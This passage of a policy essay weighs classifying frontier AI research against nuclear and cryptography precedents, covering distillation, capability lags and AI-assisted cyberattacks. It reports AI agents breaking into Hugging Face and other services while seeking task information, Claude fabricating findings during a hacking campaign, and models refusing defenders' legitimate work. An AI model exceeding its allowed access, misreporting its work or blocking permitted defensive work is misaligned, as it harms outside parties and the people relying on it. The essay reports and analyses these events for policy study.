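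The later case was SILEX, a laser process developed by the Australian company Silex Systems, which the Energy Department ruled to be Restricted Data in 2001. As with centrifuges, officials feared that it could help a country enrich uranium for weapons. Regulators still granted General Electric-Hitachi a licence in 2012 to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina, over the objections of arms control groups. No theft comparable to Khan's has come to light. SILEX is therefore the best example of a commercial technology that stayed privately owned, secret and at least potentially profitable, partly because its customers would buy uranium and never need to see the machine.

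### Cryptography

Governments had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography until the 1970s. In 1976 Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon turned it into a practical system called RSA. Banks and other companies needed codes to protect money transfers, but the NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* quotes Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician who thought in 1979 that the "surest hardship" would be the world's growing knowledge of cryptography.

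The NSA first tried to control cryptographic research through its funding. In April 1977 two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptographic work. The NSF's lawyers had already looked into a similar claim and found no law to support it. One of the officials said they would have to get a law passed. The NSF agreed to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of proposals, but would not accept secret reasons for turning them down.

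In 1978 the NSA had the patent office impose secrecy orders on two private inventions: a device for scrambling radio conversations and a cipher device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Davida received a letter forbidding him to disclose the principles of his device to anyone but federal agents, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). After press coverage of his case, senior NSA staff reviewed the order and found it unjustified. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called it a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print. He added that there would have been no order if Davida had published his work instead of seeking a patent.

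Export law didn't give the NSA a secure legal basis for stopping publication either. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional where they stopped private scientists from disclosing their own ideas. Inman disagreed, but he acknowledged in an interview that the government had no power to classify private research outside the special cases in patent and export law. He asked academics to help him find something between "that's classified" and "that's academic freedom".

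The Encryption Compendium says the NSA then sought a law to limit publication, but failed because the proposal conflicted with the aims of Congress and the Carter administration. The agency settled for a voluntary system in which researchers could send it papers before publication. Many researchers still distrusted the NSA. In August 1980 Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, learned that the NSF would not pay for parts of his research because the NSA wanted to fund them. He refused the NSA's money, partly because he didn't know what would happen if it wanted to classify his results.

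Export controls on encryption products lasted longer. American law treated encryption as a munition, so companies sold weaker versions of their software abroad. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that the government had also used the rules to restrict talks at open scientific meetings in the United States, because foreigners might be present. But by the early 1990s the programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a strong encryption program free on the internet, and online commerce could not develop without such tools. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt calls and messages but let the police decrypt them with a court order. Companies, scientists and civil liberties groups objected, and the government dropped it in 1996.

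In 1996, the US government stopped treating most commercial encryption as a munition, while Daniel Bernstein was challenging the old rules in court. In 2000, it removed most of the remaining limits on exporting retail and open-source encryption software. Officials' attempt to contain encryption research through secrecy had failed within a few years, but export rules, a lighter control, had weakened American products sold abroad for much longer.

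### How far AI resembles the classified cases

In the nuclear cases, officials could explain how centrifuges, SILEX and laser fusion related to a nuclear bomb, and the law defined in advance which subject was secret. The closest AI equivalents are models that can break into computer systems, because officials can test them and point to the damage they might do. A better training method is much harder to link to a particular weapon. In that respect it is more like the mathematics behind encryption, which was useful to banks as well as to the NSA's targets.

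Officials also arguably had a law they could use. The NSA had none that covered cryptography in general, and officials today have none for AI research. They might instead get a company's consent, as the KMS case shows. An agency could offer a developer a contract that paid nothing but placed a particular line of research under government control, which might be enough to satisfy the executive order on classification. In 1967 the AEC's own lawyers disliked governing by negotiation because companies could end up with different terms for no good reason. The same objection would apply to AI.

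The government understood the nuclear technologies at least as well as the companies did. Livermore had been working on laser fusion for years before Brueckner, and AEC contractors had the best American centrifuges by 1964. In AI the companies are ahead, and in 2026 they had to tell the NSA about their own encryption discoveries. Officials could still classify what companies reported, but they would depend on the companies to recognise what was dangerous. Expertise was not enough either, since the NSA failed despite being expert in cryptography.

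Centrifuge secrecy also required the cooperation of everyone who was publishing, which meant four friendly governments and a handful of research groups. The Soviet Union had centrifuges too, but it did not publish its designs, and McCone told Congress that he was mainly worried about other countries. American secrecy could therefore be useful even though the main rival already knew how to build centrifuges. Frontier AI fits this pattern poorly as long as Chinese companies give away the weights of strong models. It would fit better if Beijing kept its best models secret, or if only a few American models had the dangerous capability.

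Whether a technology already had a market made the biggest difference. In 1960 no company was selling uranium enriched in centrifuges, and KMS never sold fusion power, so classifying the research interrupted no existing sales. In 1954, when companies wanted to build nuclear reactors, Congress loosened the law to let them see secret reactor data under government security rules. Cryptography already had customers when the NSA tried to contain it, and those customers needed the code on their own machines. AI has a far larger market than cryptography had then. But a company that sells only a model's answers is in some ways more like a uranium enricher, and SILEX suggests that such a business could survive classification.

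Finally, a thief who stole nuclear secrets still had a lot to do. After Khan brought home centrifuge blueprints, Pakistan had to find special equipment, build thousands of machines and make them work together. Someone who stole a training method would also still need a large data centre and skilled engineers, but a thief who stole a model's weights and had enough computers could be using the model within days. Secrecy about methods could therefore be worthwhile even if it lasted only a few years, as it was with centrifuges, but a single theft could end most of the benefit of keeping weights secret.

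## Whether stopping the spread of AI is worth the cost of secrecy

By Union Carbide's estimates, centrifuge secrecy delayed other countries by two or three years, and it interrupted no existing sales. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, already have a large business that classification could disrupt, and their closest competitors are only months behind. Whether classification would be worth its cost depends on how AI capabilities spread and how much of that spread a government could prevent by cheaper means.

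### Four ways a capability spreads

A rival that steals a model's weights can run the model once it has enough computers. Classification would help prevent theft by requiring isolated networks and vetted staff, but a company can take most of the same precautions, with government help, while the weights remain ordinary company property. Classification mainly adds legal force. The company can't drop the precautions to save money, and an employee who breaks the rules may go to prison.

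Algorithmic secrets can leak whenever an engineer changes jobs, and physical security can't prevent that. Classification probably makes the most difference for these secrets, since it would stop people from publishing a method or describing it to a new employer, and would let officials decide who learns it.

A rival can also copy a model by distillation, which means asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the replies. Secrecy about weights and methods does little to prevent this, because the company sends the replies to anyone who pays. To stop distillation through classification, a government would have to keep the model off the market or let only approved customers use it, and those are the most expensive kinds of secrecy.

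Finally, secrecy can deprive other teams of hints but can't stop them from making the same discovery independently. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, separately found the encryption weaknesses that the companies announced in December 2026. At present few teams can afford to work at the frontier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about 90 percent. That share may not last. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that the spread of hardware and better algorithms could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to, and that they might not notice when they had passed that point. Barnett therefore recommends acting early.

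### Copying a model through its answers

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

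The numbers were much larger by the summer. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba. Each request included an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Another model learns more from the written reasoning than from the answer alone.

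The NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, took up the accusation in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. The agencies also consider DeepSeek's published training cost of under $6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. If they are right, DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence of independent discovery than it seemed in early 2025.

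The claims of copying warrant some caution. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. And a count of exchanges indicates how hard someone tried to copy a model, but doesn't measure how much of the new model's ability came from the old one.

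The companies have since improved their defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes automated attacks that tried to recover the hidden reasoning behind an earlier answer. The attacks succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

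Hiding the reasoning may slow copying less than these numbers suggest. OpenAI trained two copies of the same "student" model, one on a stronger model's exact reasoning and the other on what an ordinary user sees. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it was ahead only when both students could use the most computing power OpenAI tested. A rival willing to train for longer can therefore learn a lot from what any customer sees.

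None of these defences required a state secret. The three agencies publicly advised companies to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share information with each other. The defences meant that Anthropic turned away significant revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. But most customers would hardly notice them, because the company's safety system wrongly flags fewer than one case in a thousand, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Taking the model off the market would have stopped the copying more completely, but Anthropic would have lost all the revenue from the model.

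### How far behind the followers are

To measure a follower's lag, evaluators give many models the same tasks, find an older leading model that did about as well as the follower, and count the months between the two releases.

CAISI did this in the spring of 2026 with 35 models and 16 benchmarks (sets of test tasks). It gave each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, fitting the scores to the results so that a model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested, scored about the same as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it seemed only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its own list of benchmarks before seeing the results.

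*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks and also tested them on simulated company networks. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists results from the group's index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Evaluator | Date | Comparison | Lag |
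|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | Chinese models behind American ones, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed ones, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed ones, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed ones, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of open models' lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

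It is harder to say whether the lag is growing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the followers were catching up. Epoch AI's general figure, however, rose slightly from about three months in October 2025. CAISI's chart shows the United States pulling away from China, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which the gap stayed roughly constant. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, forecasts that chip controls and better defences against distillation may widen the lag to as much as nine months.

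All these figures compare released models. Companies use their best models internally before announcing them, and Kokotajlo guesses that this period lasts three to nine months. The lag behind the leaders' best models is therefore longer than these figures.

An average can also hide a sudden jump in one skill. Uren (2026) was premature in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had caught up enough to make restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos pointless. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a July test in which models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a company network that nobody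 was defending in one of ten attempts, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Uren was wrong only briefly. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. It used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Anthropic had restricted Mythos in April, so defenders had about half a year before anyone could download a model that did part of the same work.

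Company secrecy produced these lags without classification, and distillation probably shortened them. Classification would have to lengthen them considerably to be worth much.

### What security without classification can achieve

In a 2024 study of how to protect model weights, RAND defined five levels of security by the attackers each would probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 is meant to withstand criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Level 4 stops routine operations by the world's most capable spy agencies, and level 5 stops their top-priority ones. Aschenbrenner fears that China's Ministry of State Security would make stealing a model its top priority, and only level 5 would stop such an attack. RAND thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

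The levels describe what a defender can withstand, regardless of the information's legal status. Unclassified weights could in principle have level 5 protection, and a classified project with careless staff could fall well short of it.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) continues RAND's work on how to get companies to adopt such protection. It studies seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compares four approaches for AI.

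| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards required by law | High | High | Heavy |
| Security conditions for selling to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

None of the four approaches would make a developer's research a state secret. Under the strictest, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department to inspect developers, test their systems by attacking them, and suspend the operations of any that didn't comply. Mitch and colleagues think this could defend against hostile states, though at the highest cost to companies. Even the mildest approach could give developers access to the government's test attacks and its programmes for vetting staff.

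A fair assessment would compare classification with the best security a government could require or pay for while leaving the work unclassified. Supporters of classification often compare it instead with the security companies have now, which few people defend.

### A break-even rule

The comparison can be put as a simple rule. Let *q* be the chance that a dangerous capability spreads if the government helps companies with their security, and *r* the chance if it classifies the work. *H* is the harm if the capability spreads. The expected harm is *qH* with assistance and *rH* with classification, so classification is the better choice only if

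(*q* − *r*) × *H* > the extra cost of classification.

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 0.3, *r* is 0.2 and classification costs $100 billion more than assistance. Classification then prevents the spread in one case out of ten, so it is worth the extra money only if the spread would cause more than $1 trillion in harm ($100 billion ÷ 0.1). An engineered pandemic could easily cause that much harm, but even a very bad cyberattack might not.

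If the capability is just as likely to spread under classification as without it, *q* − *r* is zero, and secrecy is not worth its cost no matter how large the harm *H* is. People who agree on how dangerous AI is can therefore still disagree about secrecy.

Independent discovery brings *r* closer to *q*. Suppose the chances of a theft or leak are still 30 and 20 percent, and other teams have an even chance of making the discovery themselves in every six months. The capability stays contained only if nobody steals or leaks it and no other team discovers it. After six months, the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 with assistance and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 with classification, so *q* has risen to 0.65 and *r* to 0.60. The gap between them has halved, so the harm needed to justify classification has doubled.

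| Time since the discovery | *q* | *r* | *q* − *r* | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | $1,000 billion |
| 6 months | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | $2,000 billion |
| 12 months | 0.825 | 0.80 | 0.025 | $4,000 billion |
| 24 months | 0.956 | 0.95 | 0.006 | $16,000 billion |

After two years, the break-even harm is about half of annual US GDP. If the lag is similar to those evaluators have measured, classification has very little effect on whether a capability ever spreads.

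Classification might still affect when AI capabilities spread. A theft that happens six months before others would have made the discovery takes away six months of safety. If classification makes such a theft 10 percentage points less likely, it gains an average of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 months, or about 18 days. To cover an extra cost of $100 billion, each month of delay would then have to be worth about $167 billion. That figure would be $111 billion with a lag of nine months and $250 billion with a lag of four. Delay is worth something only if defenders use it, as Mozilla did when it repaired Firefox with Mythos.

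The answer also depends on who gets the capability. A terrorist group has no frontier data centre and won't discover a new training method, so for such a group *r* might stay low for years. But the group could get the capability without discovering anything if a company released the weights of a model that has it. AISI stresses that such a release is permanent, because people can remove the safeguards and keep copies on private machines. American secrecy would therefore protect against terrorists only until someone, most likely a Chinese company, released the weights of a strong enough model.

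Narrow secrets are easier to justify under this rule. Suppose officials classified one especially dangerous method, known to a few hundred people, and let the company keep selling its models. If that cost an extra $5 billion and lowered the chance of spread by only 5 percentage points, it would be worth doing if the spread would cause more than $100 billion in harm. Someone could reasonably support this and still oppose classifying the industry's research as a whole.

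If secrecy makes developers more likely to overlook a fault in a model, or makes China more likely to attack a data centre, an assessment of secrecy should count those expected harms as well as the financial cost. They could be as large as the harm that secrecy was meant to prevent.

### Who would pay for the computing

Classification would slow research, because fewer people could work on each problem. It would also reduce sales, by an amount that depends on what becomes secret. A company that had to protect a single method might lose almost nothing, while one that could sell only to approved customers might lose most of its income.

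Lost sales would slow research further, since current and expected sales fund the computing. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025. If secrecy had discouraged a third of that spending, the loss would have been $100 billion in one year, not counting any delay to research. The developers are also poorly placed to survive an interruption. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, most of them have debt-to-income ratios that would be acceptable in few other industries.

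According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. Yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. This could mean that computing power matters less than people suppose, and that American companies could lose much of it and keep most of their lead. But Chinese developers also learn from American models, so the small lag doesn't show how well they would do alone, or how well a leader with less computing power would do with no one ahead to learn from.

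A government could try to replace the lost money, but covering all $300 billion would require very large cuts, taxes or borrowing. By comparison, the Genesis Mission's whole budget is $1 billion. The bill would also keep growing. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that costs at the leading edge multiply by between two and three and a half each year. If that continued, a government that took over a cost of $10 billion would face one of $40 billion to $120 billion two years later.

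Congress has paid for enormous projects in wartime, and it might do so again after a bad enough scare. In peacetime, it would have to approve steeply rising sums each year for work that most of its members couldn't examine. Officials could reduce the bill by paying only for security and leaving investors to fund the models, as Harris and Harris propose. But investors would agree only if the project could sell something, and rivals could train their own models on the answers of any model it sold, a method called distillation. Tighter limits on distillation would therefore leave the government paying for more of the computing.

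### Whether a few months could be decisive

People who favour secrecy can accept nearly all of this and still reply that a lead of a few months may be enough. David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted by 80,000 Hours. The argument is much stronger if AI speeds up AI research.

If a rival always stays exactly six months behind, the gap in ability between the two sides is whatever the leader has achieved in the past six months. If AI doubles the speed of research, that gap is a year of progress at the old pace. If AI makes research ten times faster, the gap is five years of progress, which could make two otherwise similar armies very unequal. METR's findings about Anthropic make a doubling realistic already, but nobody has shown that a tenfold speedup will happen.

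Most of the harm would then come from a theft during a short, critical period. Others making the same discoveries a year later would matter little, because the leader might have secured its position by then. Each month of delay could be worth well over the $167 billion that the break-even rule requires.

However, secrecy also slows the leader. With a six-month lead and the illustrative 10-percentage-point reduction in the chance of theft, classification preserves 0.6 months of lead on average. Over two years, a 2.5 percent slowdown in research would erase that gain. Clearances, isolated networks and the loss of most foreign engineers would very likely slow a company by more than that.

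The result changes if theft is almost certain without classification, as Harris and Harris's view of Chinese spying implies. If *q* is 0.9 and classification could lower it to 0.3, secrecy would preserve 3.6 months on average and would be worthwhile as long as it slowed research by less than 15 percent over the two years. So the argument about a decisive lead also requires that companies would be nearly defenceless even with government help, and that classification would protect them well. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the view of Mitch and colleagues that legally required standards could defend against hostile states.

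Barnett and Scher point out that even with a lead, an American project would still have to turn its better AI into a decisive advantage over every other country. They consider the whole attempt unacceptably dangerous. If they are right, a few extra months are worth much less than Sacks suggests, unless the leader uses the time to make its AI safe.

Classification would also be hard to time, because it takes months or years to give thousands of people security clearances and build secure data centres. If officials waited until AI was clearly accelerating research, they would disrupt the work just when they were trying to protect it. If they started well before that, the companies would lose sales for years, and therefore some of the computing power that keeps the United States ahead.

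## Whether an attack or military shock would lead to classification

In the days after an attack, officials may have to decide whether to classify AI research, with little time to work out the downsides. The benefits of secrecy would depend on whose AI did the damage. A foreign state might attack with AI built in its own country or with a model rented from an American company, or an American company's own system might cause harm that nobody intended. Secrecy about American research could help only if the dangerous ability came from that research and reached the attacker in a way that secrecy would have prevented.

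### Attacks with foreign AI

In early December 2026, the *New York Times* reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaking into several federal agencies using an AI tool called Artex. The targets included sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. Artex automates attacks, so its users can hit many organisations in quick succession. China's embassy in Washington denied involvement.

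The Asian Age's *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in FBI, CIA Breaches Using AI* adds that officials did not yet know how far the breaches extended, or whether they differed much from earlier Chinese spying. CISA warned that tools like Artex were making intrusions faster and larger in scale. The senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee asked the administration to rebuild CISA after job cuts. Trump played the matter down, saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us."

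Secrecy about American research would probably not have prevented these breaches. A Chinese engineer had released Artex that summer to help organisations strengthen their defences, and hackers then used it for attacks. Such tools mostly exploit known flaws that organisations haven't yet fixed. However, neither outlet names the AI model that powered Artex, so some of the technology may have been American.

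The same doubt applies to an attack on Taiwan's government in July. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. They then moved on to the island's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* reports that Dream, the Israeli security company that found the evidence, thought the operator was very probably connected to China but couldn't tell which model the agents used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack but didn't name a culprit, according to SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*.

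The evidence about DeepSeek is firmer. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs that show hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek's models throughout their operations. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, such groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work. They liked DeepSeek because it was cheap and had weak safeguards. TeamT5 had not yet seen them use the more powerful Kimi K3, which it thought cost too much to run.

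These hackers did damage with models well behind the American frontier, so hiding the newest American methods would have made little difference to them. American agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling American models, so some of its ability may have come from American companies. But it would have come through the answers those companies sell to customers.

### Attacks with an American company's model

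The best-documented attack using an American model took place in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the hackers had to check its work.

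Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned the accounts, warned the targets and shared what it knew with the authorities, then published a report in November. The executive order that set up classified tests of hacking ability came almost seven months later. By then, Mythos had given officials another reason to act.

Classifying Claude's weights and training methods would not have stopped this campaign. The hackers accessed the model as customers and pretended to work for legitimate security firms. They could have done the same if the weights and methods had been classified, as long as Anthropic was still allowed to sell access. Stricter customer checks might have kept them out, and a government can require those without classifying anything.

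Anthropic could detect the campaign because it ran on Anthropic's own service. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that attacks with Chinese models are harder to trace and stop, partly because the companies behind those models don't report criminal use of them. If classification took American models off the market and drove such hackers elsewhere, American officials would also lose one of their better sources of warning.

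An attack may not fit neatly into either category. In June 2026, researchers uncovered a Chinese spying campaign that used both Claude Code and a DeepSeek model. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) lists government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan among the campaign's targets, along with financial firms on three continents. After a serious attack of this kind, people who already wanted to restrict American companies could blame Claude, and their opponents could blame DeepSeek.

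### Harm from an American company's own system

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents were looking for information that would help them finish their test tasks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both running with weaker safeguards than usual. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that the agents also got into accounts at four other services.

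According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had attacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the break-in a week later. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Anthropic then reported that its models had hacked into three companies' systems, and Meta disclosed a similar incident.

At first the official response was mild. CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* quotes a White House official saying that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser, was monitoring the situation. Trump said he was looking at controls. Two weeks later, his former adviser Steve Bannon and the Democratic senator Ron Wyden were blaming inaction on the president's ties to the technology industry, according to The Korea Times' *Trump's tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans, Democrats* (2026). Bannon wanted at least a rudimentary regulator.

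A Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the incident as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their strongest models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Developers would also have to report certain events, such as those causing ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage. But the reporting rule excludes events during structured testing, so it might not have covered the incident its sponsors cited.

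Legislators in a hurry tend to use bills that have already been drafted. In July 2026, that was a bill about shutting models down, in a draft dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. People who want a crisis to lead to classification would need to have their own bill ready beforehand.

Secrecy would have addressed the wrong problem, because nobody had stolen anything from OpenAI. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI for lowering the safeguards in an environment it had not properly isolated, and they reject the popular description of the agents as having gone rogue. Classified work has to run on networks cut off from the internet, and such a network would probably have contained the agents. But a safety regulator could require the same isolation and leave OpenAI free to explain what went wrong. If the tests had been classified, OpenAI might have needed permission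 to tell Hugging Face who had attacked it.

### Frightening abilities without an attack

Anthropic's Mythos model changed American policy in the spring of 2026, before anyone was known to have used it in an attack. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could fix their software first. Mythos found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. R&D World reports that it helped Mozilla fix more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox as an earlier version of Claude had found. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, used it to find 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered its false-alarm rate better than human testers'. OpenAI similarly restricted its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

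Officials could have anticipated this. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published measurements of how far the best public models got in a simulated attack on a company. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that, over 18 months, the models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and that a full attempt cost about £65. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since testified that the newest models' hacking abilities followed a long-standing trend and were not an unexpected jump. The British figures support that claim, although the industry has an interest in calming people down.

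If the trend was visible, Mythos probably alarmed Washington because it produced a long list of real flaws, many in software the government uses, and well-known companies confirmed them. A graph of test scores is easier to ignore. The June order on testing and the export order against Anthropic followed within about ten weeks, so officials evidently don't need to see damage before they act. The espionage campaign of 2025 was a real attack by a hostile state, but it had only a handful of victims and seems to have affected policy much less.

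The encryption discoveries also alarmed officials, even though no attack had occurred. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) explains that researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*, the companies restricted access to the findings even among their own staff and withheld their testing methods and the dates of the discoveries from the public.

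But the government could not keep the whole subject secret, because banks and network operators will not replace their encryption unless somebody tells them it is weak. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected. Officials and companies publicised the danger but kept the mathematics secret, which is roughly what a careful classification system would try to do.

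Cooperation also had limits. The NSA had asked both companies to suspend the research, but their statement argued that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this as apparent confirmation that they were still running encryption tests. If so, the companies did not fully accept the NSA's request, and the agency had no obvious legal way to enforce it.

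### A rival's lead or a surprise in war

A military shock might come from evidence that China had pulled ahead in military AI. So far, fear of China has mostly made American officials less willing to restrict AI companies, so such evidence might not lead to classification. In September 2026, after the summer's hacks, Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and promised not to stifle the industry's growth. Johnson (2026), in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, notes that administration officials have consistently used the Chinese threat to argue for fewer rules. Classification would slow American companies more than most of the rules those officials oppose.

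Secrecy also does less for a country that has fallen behind, because its rival has less to learn from it and it mostly needs money, engineers and computing power. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, Congress responded by creating NASA, a civilian agency with a duty to share its results widely. Meanwhile, the government built spy satellites in secret. A Chinese lead in military AI might well produce a similar division, with more classified weapons work and more public money for other AI work.

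Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* reports that many experts think China is placing hackers inside its rivals' critical networks so it can disrupt services if fighting breaks out. If investigators found that AI agents had cut power to several American cities in the first week of a war over Taiwan, officials would immediately classify how the attack worked and how they were responding. They could do so under existing rules because the information would be the government's own.

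Officials would have a reason to go further if they thought the enemy was still learning from American companies. Publishing a method or selling a model to the public could look like helping an enemy, and few legislators would want to defend it. Judges might well defer to the president too. War is therefore the most likely setting for secrecy across the whole industry, even if the attacker used only Chinese AI and American secrecy could not have helped prevent the attack.

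### Fast secrecy against the defenders' need for access

Even sensible officials might impose broad secrecy after an attack, because they have to act before they know what the enemy has learned. They can later release a document they classified unnecessarily, but they can't take back one they released by mistake. The patent office lifted nearly all its World War II secrecy orders within months of the Japanese surrender, but rivalry over AI has no obvious end date, so secrecy imposed in a hurry might last much longer.

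The crisis of July 2026 brought some secrecy. Johnson reports that the administration made a second agreement with the leading developers on testing models before release and did not publish it. This hid the government's dealings with the companies but did not make the companies' research a state secret.

The main pressure against secrecy after an attack comes from the people who have to repair the damage. When Hugging Face's staff tried to fight off OpenAI's agents, they first turned to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated it as dangerous. The team switched to an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese company, according to Fortune (2026). Classification could put many more defenders in that position. For example, few of the people who work at hospitals and electricity companies, or who volunteer to maintain much of the world's free software,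 have security clearances.

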